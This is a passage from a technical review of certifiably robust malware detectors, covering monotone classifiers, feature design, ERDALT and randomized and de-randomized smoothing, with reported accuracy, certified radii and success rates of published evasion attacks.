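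The monotone model is better against pure insertions, while the models trained on both insertions and deletions are better against attackers who do both. Robust A+B is a poor choice if additions are the main threat. When the gradient attack could insert content in 41 subtrees, it fooled Robust A+B on every file, at least in feature space. Robust A+B+E is a closer rival to the monotone model because the two have nearly the same false positive rate. Its proved resistance to unlimited insertions is about 10 points lower, but it is much more resistant to moved exploits.

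However, the deletion figures exaggerate the monotone model's weakness. Judging by the number of cases Chen and colleagues checked for property A, the malicious PDFs had only four or five top-level subtrees on average. Deleting any one of them often deletes the exploit, and a detector that then calls the file benign is right. The moving attack is a real weakness, but it depends on features that record where the exploit is. A feature that records whether a file contains JavaScript anywhere would not change when the exploit moved. Incer and colleagues did something similar by giving each library one feature, regardless of how the program loads it.

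### Properties that hold for every input

A VRA of 99% describes the test files. New malware may differ from them, and an attacker can look for a starting file that has no certificate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore train classifiers whose properties hold for every possible input. Monotonicity is one such *global* property, and they add four main ones:

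- **Stability:** setting a chosen feature to any value changes the score by at most a fixed amount. Sec-SVM's weight bounds do the same for a linear model.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier is at least 98% confident that something is malicious, changing features that are cheap to manipulate cannot make the verdict benign.
- **Redundancy:** to overturn a confident verdict, an attacker must change features in every one of several groups.
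- **Small neighbourhood:** small changes to any number of features, each measured against that feature's normal variation, have only a limited effect on the score.

Training starts with boosted trees rewritten as a sum of if-then rules. A solver searches all pairs of inputs for one that breaks a property. In a detector of web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, for example, it found that raising the number of background threads from one to three lowered the score. Training continues with a constraint that rules out this violation, and the solver searches again. The process ends when no violation exists or when the constraints cannot all be satisfied.

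A detector of Twitter spam accounts with all five properties caught 81.6% of spammers with 2.4% false positives, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for ordinary XGBoost. For spam links, a model with the high-confidence property detected 97.6%, while one trained without the features that attackers can easily change detected 79.9%. Designers may therefore be able to keep some easily faked features, the kind that Incer and colleagues discarded. But the high-confidence guarantee covers only an attacker who changes one such feature, and that model's false positive rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary XGBoost.

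None of these tests used malware files, and the datasets had at most 25 features. Even so, the median training time on the largest dataset was three days, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. It's unclear whether the method could handle the thousands of features a malware detector uses.

### Different limits for different features

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a perturbation set that gives each feature xⱼ its own range, [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ], which is wider when the feature is easy for an attacker to change and narrower when it is hard. Setting lⱼ to zero and leaving hⱼ unlimited would describe an attacker who can only add.

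Their training method judges each split of a decision tree by how well it works after an attack. In their example, one split classifies all six training files correctly, but the attacker can push two of them across the threshold, which leaves 67% correct. Another split gets one file wrong, but the attacker can't push any file across it, so it stays at 83%. The method chooses the second split. On Twitter spam links, their best model multiplied the cost of evasion by 10.6. Training with wider limits on the attacker's changes generally reduced accuracy but did not always make the model more robust.

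*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to adversarial training. It replaces the usual limit on a change δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω can give each feature its own limit or account for features that tend to vary together. One version derives Ω from how features vary among benign files, so the simulated attacks change malware in ways that look natural for benign software.

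Erdemir and colleagues tested this on Windows malware altered by attacks that add bytes to working files. These attacks affected only three groups of features, and a model trained on changes to just those groups generally did best. The version with limits based on benign files usually came close, and training it required no knowledge of the attack. Designers can also learn the set of allowed changes from recorded attacks. On PDFs modified by EvadeML, the defence success rate was 11.1% for ordinary training, 87.4% with uniform limits and 92.9% with limits based on benign files. Accuracy on unmodified PDFs fell from 99.5% to about 98% with either kind of limit. The attacked PDFs appear to come from an existing collection, so the attack had probably not been adapted to these models. The team calculated certificates only for spam detection, so the robustness of the malware classifiers is not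 proved.

### Recent tests of the chosen set

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared training on realistic and unrealistic examples in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, protected models against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

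Recent experiments tested attacks that go beyond the set used in training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) took detectors that adapt to newer malware and trained them to resist changes of size 2/255 or 8/255, a scale based on the 256 brightness levels of an image pixel. The models learned to resist changes up to the size used in training, but not larger ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found much the same with Magika, Google's model for identifying file types. Training on changes of 5 to 15 bytes helped against very small attacks, but larger ones still worked, and stronger training reduced accuracy on ordinary files.

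Neither result counts against proved properties themselves, since both defences used adversarial training. The Android benchmark that *DeepTrust* (2025) uses has a separate track that tests detectors against realistic changes by having attackers modify real apps instead of feature vectors.

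## Features that an attacker can only increase

The guarantee for monotone classifiers holds only if added content cannot lower the values of their features. Otherwise, the monotonicity constraint gives no protection, however strictly training enforces it.

An attacker can lower an entry in a byte histogram by appending other bytes. The histogram has 256 entries, each recording the share of a file's bytes that have a particular value. Suppose a malicious program has 100,000 bytes, 2,000 of them have the value 232, and a monotone model treats a high share of this byte as a sign of malware. If the attacker appends 300,000 zeros, the 2,000 bytes remain, but their share falls from 2% to 0.5%, which lowers the score.

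Requiring non-negative weights does little to protect a linear model of the byte histogram. The histogram's 256 shares always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every weight raises every file's score by that number. Raising the threshold by the same amount leaves every verdict unchanged. Any linear model of the histogram can therefore be converted into one with no negative weights that makes the same mistakes and is vulnerable to the same attacks.

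### Which features additions can lower

Many Windows detectors use a standard set of features called EMBER. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published these features for 1.1 million programs, along with code that turns any other Windows program into the same 2,351 numbers. *EMBER2024* (2025) describes the format as broadly adopted, and its latest version still includes the byte histogram. EMBER mixes features that additions can only raise with features that they can lower:

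| Feature | Effect of added content |
|---|---|
| File size | Can only rise |
| Number of imported functions | Can only rise |
| Number of web addresses in the file | Can only rise |
| Share of bytes with a given value | Falls when the attacker adds other bytes |
| Average length of the readable strings | Falls when the attacker adds short strings |
| Entropy (randomness) of the characters in those strings | Can rise or fall |

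A designer can sometimes fix an average by replacing it with a total. Entropy per byte falls when someone appends a run of zeros to random-looking data, but entropy per byte multiplied by the number of bytes never falls, whatever is appended. The byte histogram is even easier to fix. EMBER's code counts each byte value and then divides the counts by the file size, so a designer can skip the division and keep counts that added content cannot lower.

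The repaired features may not be much use. A large legitimate program usually contains more of every byte than a small malicious one, so a monotone model that uses only the byte counts must score the legitimate program at least as high as the malicious one.

Whether an attacker can lower a feature by adding content also depends on how software stores the feature. There is no limit to the number of function names a program might import, so Anderson and Roth use *feature hashing*, which assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. By default, the scikit-learn version they use adds one to the slot for some names and subtracts one for others, so that names sharing a slot tend to cancel out. An extra import can therefore lower a feature.

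### An order on programs

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, defines robustness by the transformations available to the attacker rather than by the size of a change. If M is the set of these transformations, P ≤ₘ P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ by applying any number of them. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) had already defined attackers by their available transformations, for programmers who disguise their coding style.

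The designer still has to list the transformations, as with the perturbation sets for PDFs, but M can include more than additions. For instance, the attacker might be able to replace a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one, and later change it back. Each version is then ≤ₘ the other, so a feature map whose values no transformation lowers must give both versions identical features.

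The earlier proof for additions also applies to any set M of transformations that never lower a feature. No sequence of transformations from M can get flagged malware past a monotone classifier. Gimenez and colleagues note that a designer could instead use any classifier with only features that attackers can't change at all. They reject this option because attackers can change almost every static feature to some extent, for example by adding useless sections or system calls.

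### The converse

Gimenez and colleagues also claim the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier on some transformed version of its features. Herzog and colleagues cite them as showing that monotonicity is sufficient and necessary for robustness to additive attacks, but the proof by Gimenez and colleagues doesn't establish the converse for scores.

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if, whenever P ≤ₘ P′,

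f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

This definition of robustness protects only the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 and added content can lower one malicious file's score from 4.5 to 3.2, but no further. If added content also can't push any other flagged malware below the threshold, the detector is robust by this definition, although its score is not monotone. The proof ranks programs by their scores and relies on the assumption that no transformation can lower a robust detector's score, which is false in this example. Elsewhere in their paper, Herzog and colleagues also distinguish the two properties, describing a score that never falls as stronger than a verdict that never changes.

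The formal statement of the converse also omits the condition that attackers cannot lower the transformed features. It requires the final classifier to be monotone in those features, but without the missing condition, the statement is true of every detector, including one that a single added string can fool. The transformed feature can be the detector's own score, and a classifier that returns this score unchanged is monotone.

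The converse does hold for verdicts. Let v be 1 if the detector flags a program and 0 if it doesn't. If the detector is robust, no transformation can lower v from 1 to 0, so v is a feature that attackers can only increase, and flagging a program when v = 1 is a monotone rule. A graded score can also be turned into such a feature by giving each program the lowest score that the original detector would give to any program the attacker could make from it. If the attacker turns P into P′, anything they can make from P′ they can also make from P, so this worst-case score never falls. For a robust detector, it gives the same verdicts as the original score.

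Neither construction shows a designer which features to use, because the first needs a finished robust detector and the second needs a search over every program the attacker could make. But they do show that a monotone classifier can produce any robust set of verdicts, as long as the designer can choose the features freely. This supports Gimenez and colleagues' view that designers should tackle evasion in the feature map and not only in the classifier. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey, likewise calls robust feature extraction the main challenge.

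### Learning safe combinations from recorded attacks

Incer and colleagues repaired some features by hand, for example by merging the different ways of importing a library. Gimenez and colleagues try to learn such repairs from recorded attacks. They call their method ERDALT, for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation".

In their example, an attacker replaces a call to a function named CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx. Let c and e be the numbers of calls to each. The swap lowers c by one and raises e by one, so a monotone classifier that uses both counts isn't safe. A weighted sum

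a·c + b·e

changes by b − a. The swap therefore can't lower the sum as long as b is at least a. If the attacker can also swap in the other direction, a and b have to be equal, and the safe feature is the total number of calls to either function.

ERDALT has two parts that are trained together. The first is a linear layer that computes many weighted sums of the original features. For each recorded attack, training subtracts the original program's features from those of the modified program and penalises any weighted sum that this difference would lower. Another penalty pushes each sum towards a single original feature. The second part is a monotone neural network that learns to separate malware from benign programs using these sums.

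Because the first layer is linear, the method also covers attacks made up of several steps. If no single step lowers any of the sums, then no combination of steps can, in any order and however often the attacker repeats them. The proof assumes that transformations can change the features in only finitely many ways, and that training included all of them. Call counts fit this assumption, since replacing one call has the same effect on the counts in any program.

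Byte shares don't fit it, because appending 1,000 zeros changes the shares much more in a small file than in a large one. A weighted sum of byte shares can't be safe in general unless all its weights are equal, because an attacker can otherwise append the byte with the lowest weight and pull the sum down towards that weight. With equal weights, the sum is the same for every file, so it can't help detect malware. ERDALT could offset the drop by including file size in the sum, but otherwise its combinations of byte shares are safe only against attacks like those used in its training.

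A simpler method is to drop every feature that any recorded attack lowered and train on the rest. In the example, this would discard the CreateFile count and any information it gives about malware that uses the function, while ERDALT could keep the combined count. On the EMBER features, this method removed all the byte features and 98% of the string features, while ERDALT used 85% of the byte features and 94% of the string features.

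### Better features against a monotone constraint

Gimenez and colleagues needed working programs to attack, but the EMBER dataset contains only features, so they used another collection, with 100 samples from each of 670 malware families and 16,611 benign programs. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. The malware in the test set came from the other 550 families.

They computed the EMBER features for these programs, along with 40 features of their own that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to lower. Some of the 40 record signs of tampering, such as a missing signature. Others are totals, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and the total entropy of a section.

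For each detector, they took 200 malicious files that it had flagged and ran eight automated attacks on them, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks used only the detector's output and kept the malware working. Robustness in the table below is the share of files that none of the eight attacks got past the detector. (The paper's written definition says the opposite, but it treats a robustness of 0% as meaning that every attack succeeded.)

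| Model | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

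The monotone constraint gave no protection on the EMBER features. The attacks got 53 of the 200 files past the monotone trees and 50 past the ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The monotone network did clearly worse than the ordinary one.

Changing the features helped every model. Even without any constraint, the nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a file by the training files most similar to it, went from failing on every file to resisting all the attacks on 93.5% of them.

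Incer and colleagues left open how much of the accuracy loss comes from discarding features and how much from the constraint. In these results, replacing EMBER with the 40 features lowered the AUC of boosted trees by 5 points, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 16. The constraint may reduce accuracy less with a richer set of features, since it lowered the AUC of the trees that used EMBER by only 5 points. The loss is probably larger with the 40 features because several of them are totals, which tend to be high in large legitimate programs. Packed malware may also import very few functions, and a monotone model can't learn to treat that as suspicious, as an ordinary model can.

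### ERDALT against simpler defences

For the next comparison, every defence could learn from 1,033 recorded attacks. All the models used the EMBER features.

| Defence | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| Dropping lowered features | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
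| Dropping lowered features | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Dropping lowered features | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest or boosted trees | 97.6% | about 95% |

ERDALT improved the neural network on both measures, but a random forest that dropped the lowered features beat it on both, as did a random forest on the 40 hand-picked features. Adversarial training was about as robust as ERDALT and had a higher AUC. These results don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training and manual feature selection. Some of ERDALT's disadvantage may come from the type of model, because neural networks generally did worse than trees on these files. The fairest comparison would have been with a neural network that dropped the lowered features, which Gimenez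 and colleagues didn't test.

ERDALT's two parts, a linear layer and a monotone constraint, were also tested separately. The linear layer alone raised the network's robustness from 82.0% to 91.0% and its AUC from 91.6% to 94.3%. The monotone constraint alone lowered both. Adding the constraint to the linear layer raised robustness from 91.0% to 96.0% but lowered AUC by 1.3 points. The constraint therefore improved robustness only when the linear layer had transformed the features to suit it.

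### What a robustness of 100% leaves open

Several detectors were never evaded in these tests, but only some of them are provably robust. The ordinary network with 40 features and the monotone network both scored 100%. An attacker can raise many of the 40 features, and nothing prevents the ordinary network from lowering its score in response, but the eight attacks did not find a way to exploit this.

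Finding no evasions in 200 files is consistent with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, even for the same attacks on similar malware. An attacker with more than a minute per attempt, or with access to the model's weights, might do better. The recorded attacks also came from the same toolkit as the test attacks, so the models that dropped features were tested on the kinds of change they were designed to resist. A new attack might lower a feature that no recorded attack had changed.

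Robustness also depends on the threshold, since a detector that flagged every file would score 100% for robustness. Gimenez and colleagues don't report the false positive rates at which they ran the attacks, and readers can't work them out from the AUC.

The proof for the monotone models with the 40 features covers untried attacks, but only those that use the transformations Gimenez and colleagues considered. The researchers assumed that the attacker lacks the source code and so can't easily remove imports, but malware authors have the source code. Aditya Sood, a security engineer at the networking company Aryaka, told Help Net Security that malware such as TrickBot stores hashes of function names instead of the names and looks up the functions while running. Those functions then don't need to appear in the import list, so the number of imports can fall while the malware works as before.

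## Voting over randomly deleted copies of a file

*Randomized smoothing* classifies a file by taking a vote over many randomly altered copies of it. It needs no specially chosen features and works with any classifier, including one that reads raw bytes. If a small change to the file barely affects the mix of copies, it can't change the vote by much.

### Noise that suits files

For images, the standard method adds a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to the brightness of every pixel. The result is a grainier version of the same picture. This method doesn't suit files, because adding 0.07 to a byte with the value 116 gives 116.07, which isn't a byte. Rounding to whole numbers wouldn't help, because changing a byte by 1 can reverse an instruction. In machine code for Intel processors, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal".

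Gaussian noise also requires the original and altered files to have the same length. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one position, so nearly every byte differs in a position-by-position comparison. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. (With all three kinds of edit, this is called Levenshtein distance.) The inserted byte then counts as one edit.

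Edit distance, though, counts bytes rather than effort. Appending a megabyte of harmless text may take an attacker one command, but it counts as a million edits. By contrast, the subtree distance that Chen and colleagues used for PDFs counts adding ten thousand pages as one change. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a reasonable proxy for effort when an attack makes many small edits in succession, but concede that some attacks on malware detectors make millions of edits.

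### How RS-Del classifies a file

RS-Del, short for randomized deletion, makes its copies using deletions alone, even though its guarantee covers all three kinds of edit. In the malware experiments, it classifies a file in four steps:

1. **Copy.** Make 1,000 copies of the file. In each copy, delete every byte independently with the same probability p, and close the gaps. With p = 0.995, a copy of a 1 MB file keeps about 5,000 bytes.
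2. **Vote.** Run the base classifier, here the raw-byte network MalConv, on each copy. Flag the file if at least half of the copies look malicious.
3. **Bound the true share.** The true share of votes is the one that all possible copies would give, and there are far too many copies to check. So make another 4,000 copies and calculate a lower bound on the true share for the winning verdict. The bound holds with 95% probability.
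4. **Certify.** Convert this bound into a certified radius. If the bound is below one half, abstain.

Huang and colleagues also train the base classifier on copies with random parts deleted, because conventionally trained classifiers generally do badly at classifying them. The copies are usually not working programs, so the method can't be combined with a detector that runs files in a sandbox.

### The proof for added bytes

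Let μ be the true malicious share for a flagged file, and suppose an attacker inserts r bytes, of any kind and in any place. In a random copy of the new file, all r inserted bytes are gone with probability pʳ. Because each byte's deletion is independent of the others, the copies without inserted bytes follow exactly the same distribution as copies of the original file. The base classifier therefore calls a share μ of them malicious. Even if it calls every other copy benign, the new malicious share μ′ satisfies

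μ′ ≥ pʳ · μ

The file stays flagged as long as pʳ · μ is at least ½. The certified radius for insertions is therefore

ln(1 / (2μ)) / ln p, rounded down.

When p = 0.995, μ = 0.95 and r = 128, the factor pʳ is about 0.53, so the guaranteed malicious share of the votes is just above one half. One more byte takes it below. When r = 1,000, the factor is about 0.007 and the guaranteed share is less than 1%. The detector may still flag such a file, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

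Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 138 bytes at this deletion rate. Deleting more bytes raises the maximum radius but leaves the classifier fewer bytes to examine. For a maximum radius of one million added bytes, p would have to be so high that a copy of a 1 MB file kept less than one byte on average.

### Deleted and replaced bytes

Suppose the attacker instead deletes r bytes. A fraction pʳ of the original file's copies already lack those bytes, and these copies follow the same distribution as copies of the shortened file. A share 1 − μ of all the original's copies are classified as benign. In the worst case, all of these benign copies lack the r bytes, so the benign share for the shortened file is at most (1 − μ) / pʳ.

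If the attacker replaces r bytes, the copies that lack all of the affected bytes are again the same for both files, and they make up a fraction pʳ of each file's copies. In the worst case, all the benign votes for the original are among them, and every remaining copy of the new file also looks benign. That leaves

μ′ ≥ pʳ − (1 − μ) = μ − 1 + pʳ

The general theorem of Huang and colleagues gives this bound for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, because substitutions are the worst case. The radius is then ln(3/2 − μ) / ln p, rounded down. They prove the theorem by lining up the two files by their longest common subsequence (the longest series of bytes that appears in both files in the same order) and comparing the copies made only from those bytes.

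For p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, the formulas give these radii:

| Attacker's edits | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Deletions only | 459 bytes |
| Insertions only | 128 bytes |
| Any mixture | 119 bytes |

Checking every possible file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the classifier. RS-Del needs 5,000, but its certificate holds with 95% probability. The certificate also applies to the true share of votes, taken over all possible random deletions. Near the edge of the radius, that share may be barely above one half, so the share among 1,000 sampled copies can fall below one half by chance.

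### Accuracy and certified radii

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows programs, each split at random. Sleipnir2 has about 42,000 training files and 14,000 test files. Its malware comes from the VirusShare repository and its benign programs from a single Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages installed. VTFeed has about 223,000 training files and 28,000 test files, sampled from VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. The team adjusted the base classifier for a false positive rate of 0.5%. The radii below cover any mixture of edits.

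| Collection | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius (ceiling), bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 (6) |
| | 97% | 97.4% | 22 (22) |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 (68) |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 (138) |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 (692) |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | – |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 (22) |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 (68) |

The median radii almost reach their ceilings, so the vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files correctly and with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that RS-Del can certify radii as large as 128 bytes without significant loss of accuracy.

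That claim holds only for Sleipnir2, and even there overall accuracy greatly understates the loss, since missed malware rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. On VTFeed, the median radius reached only 68 bytes, and accuracy had by then fallen by 12 points. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, nearly all of those errors must be missed malware, so the detector missed about a quarter of the malicious files, compared with under 2% without smoothing. The paper gives no VTFeed result for the 99.5% rate. VTFeed is probably the better guide to practice because it is larger and comes from files that people submitted for scanning.

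A radius of 128 bytes is somewhat useful. Huang and colleagues ran YARA rules, hand-written patterns that analysts use to recognise malware, on some of the VTFeed programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could probably evade most of these rules with edits of that size. But the median certificate at 99.5% covers only 0.06% of a file's length, and attackers who append content usually add far more than that.

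### Attacks larger than the certified radius

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks against RS-Del, on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They used a deletion rate of 97%, which can certify at most 22 bytes, so for most of these attacks the results are measurements with no guarantee behind them. The attacks were:

- **Header fields:** changes parts of the file's header that don't affect how the program runs.
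- **DOS header:** overwrites leftover header bytes that modern versions of Windows ignore.
- **Disp:** moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- **Slack:** overwrites unused space in the file.
- **GAMMA:** appends sections copied from benign programs.

Some attackers targeted the smoothed detector directly, while others designed files to evade the ordinary MalConv and then tried them on the smoothed detector. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts changed the verdict from malicious to benign. Each cell gives the success rate on Sleipnir2, then on VTFeed.

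| Attack | Median edit distance | Ordinary MalConv | Smoothed, direct | Smoothed, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Disp, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Slack, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% | 2.9% / 1.0% |
| GAMMA, sees scores only | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% |

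Smoothing blocked nearly all the Disp and Slack files made for the ordinary model. It helped much less against attackers who knew the smoothed model's weights, and on Sleipnir2 it made the Slack attack more successful. The two header attacks rarely worked even on the ordinary model, so they are a poor test of smoothing.

GAMMA is the closest of the five to a pure additive attack, and it succeeded almost every time. Direct attacks on Sleipnir2 succeeded 54.1% of the time, but an attacker could raise that to 99.6% by preparing the same files against an ordinary MalConv. Huang and colleagues compare GAMMA to a good-word attack that overwhelms the signs of malice. Voting does not prevent this, because if an attacker appends 2.1 MB of benign sections to a 200 KB program, more than 90% of the bytes in a typical copy come from those sections.

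To explain why the detector stays accurate after so much deletion, they suggest that it may rely on signals that survive, such as byte frequencies. This points to the same weakness, because an attacker can dilute those signals by appending other bytes, as with the byte histogram.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also argues that the certificates from RS-Del are meaningful only for small edits and that the Slack, GAMMA and Disp attacks can evade RS-Del.

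### Setting a lower bar for a malicious verdict

A vendor gains little from certifying benign files, because few attackers want harmless software flagged. RS-Del can therefore flag a file when well under half of its copies look malicious. If the threshold is 5%, the attacker has to push the malicious share below 5% instead of 50%, which takes many more edits. To keep false alarms at 0.5%, Huang and colleagues made the base classifier stricter about calling any single copy malicious. The results on Sleipnir2, at a deletion rate of 99.5%, were:

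| Share of votes needed to flag | Missed malware | Median radius, malware | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |

The radius for malware quadruples with almost no loss in detection. It stops growing near the 1% threshold because the stricter base classifier's votes are no longer nearly unanimous, and the bound for mixed edits is sensitive to that. The bound for insertions is much less sensitive. By the insertion formula, the same votes that give the 582-byte radius would certify about 900 added bytes. For a defender worried mainly about additions, unequal thresholds are clearly worth using, though 900 bytes is still a small addition to a Windows program.

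### Deleting whole instructions

An attacker who edits code usually adds or changes whole instructions, each of which may be several bytes long. RS-Del can treat each instruction as a single unit by running Ghidra, a disassembler that converts a program's bytes into instructions, and then deleting whole instructions at random. Bytes outside instructions remain separate units.

Accuracy and radii on Sleipnir2 were almost the same as before (96.8% and 137 at a deletion rate of 99.5%), but the radius now counts units, so a certificate for 137 edits can cover several hundred bytes of changed code. It covers no more appended text or data than before, because every byte there still counts separately. The certificate also depends on how Ghidra divides the file. A small edit could count as many edits if it caused Ghidra to divide the code after it differently.

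### Running cost

Huang and colleagues took about 9 seconds to make 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file on a desktop computer at a 99% deletion rate. Classifying the copies took 0.04 seconds, because they are short and the classifier ran on a graphics card. The copying ran on a single processor, so better software could speed it up. Certification needs more copies, and certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. The ordinary model classified the whole set in 5 minutes.

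*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors trained on the same data, including deletion-smoothed versions of MalConv and of BBDNN, another raw-byte network. The training files date from 2017 or earlier, and the later files in the table date from 2019 to 2022. Robustness is the detection rate averaged over attacks of increasing size, up to several megabytes. The times are derived from the benchmark's speed score and are for an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

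| Detector | F1 | F1 on later files | Robustness | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 s |
| MalConv with deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 s |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 s |
| BBDNN with deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 s |

Deletion made both networks less robust by this measure, even though the smoothed versions had an easier test. They were tested only on files made to fool other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too long. The measure gives most weight to very large changes, far larger than any certificate covers, but these include additions that attackers can make easily. The smoothed versions' other main weakness was slowness. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the overall score, the smoothed BBDNN rose from 22nd place to 4th.

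### Later versions

*CERT-ED* (2024) extended RS-Del to text classifiers with more than two classes. It kept the fixed deletion rate, which suits some inputs better than others. A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length. For an input of n tokens (words or parts of words), the rate is

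p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

Here p_min is the minimum deletion rate, which applies to short inputs. When the rate is above that minimum, each copy keeps about k tokens, however long the input. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs by length and searches for the best number of tokens to keep in each group.

A deletion rate that depends on length complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds tokens makes the input longer and so raises the rate. The copies that have lost all the additions then tend to be shorter than copies of the original, and the simple comparison fails. AdaptDel's proof groups the copies by length, calculates how much rarer or more common each length becomes, and assumes that the favourable votes were concentrated in the lengths whose share falls the most.

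On four text tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the two versions increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most 2%. The paper also reports that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit can multiply the number of possible texts by millions, so a certificate that covers only a few more edits can produce an increase this large.

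Huang and colleagues ran these main experiments on text, not malware. For files, the obvious benefit would be a ceiling that grows with file size. If every copy kept about 5,000 bytes, the ceiling would be 138 bytes for a 1 MB program and roughly ten times that for a 10 MB one. Either would be about 0.014% of the file, so an attacker who doubled the file's size would still far exceed it.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives edit-distance certificates without voting, by limiting how much an edit can change a convolutional text classifier's output. *AdaptDel* reports that the method's accuracy and guarantees are both much weaker than those from smoothing.

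*Towards Certified Malware Detection* applies smoothing to 2,381 EMBER features instead of bytes. It divides the features into groups of about 50 and makes 50 copies. In each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to some of the remaining features. Zeroing so few groups can't by itself guarantee anything against an attacker who fully controls even one group, because that group is left intact in four out of five copies. RS-Del's guarantee depends on deleting nearly all of a file's bytes.

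## Voting over fixed pieces of a file

RS-Del must sample its copies because a file has too many possible copies to check them all. *De-randomized smoothing* avoids sampling by cutting a file into pieces, classifying each piece separately and taking the majority verdict. Because it classifies every piece, the vote is exact, so its certificates hold with certainty rather than with 95% probability. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2020 to defend image classifiers against an attacker who covers part of a picture with a patch. The patch can only change the votes of the pieces it touches. Attackers who edit malware also tend to put their changes in one place.

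### How each detector cuts up a file

In *DRSM* (2024), Saha, Wang and colleagues divide MalConv's 2 MB input into a fixed number of equal pieces, from 4 to 24. DRSM-8 uses eight pieces of about 250 KB each. Pieces that contain only padding get no vote, because the model would classify most of them at random. A 300 KB program therefore has only two votes under DRSM-8.

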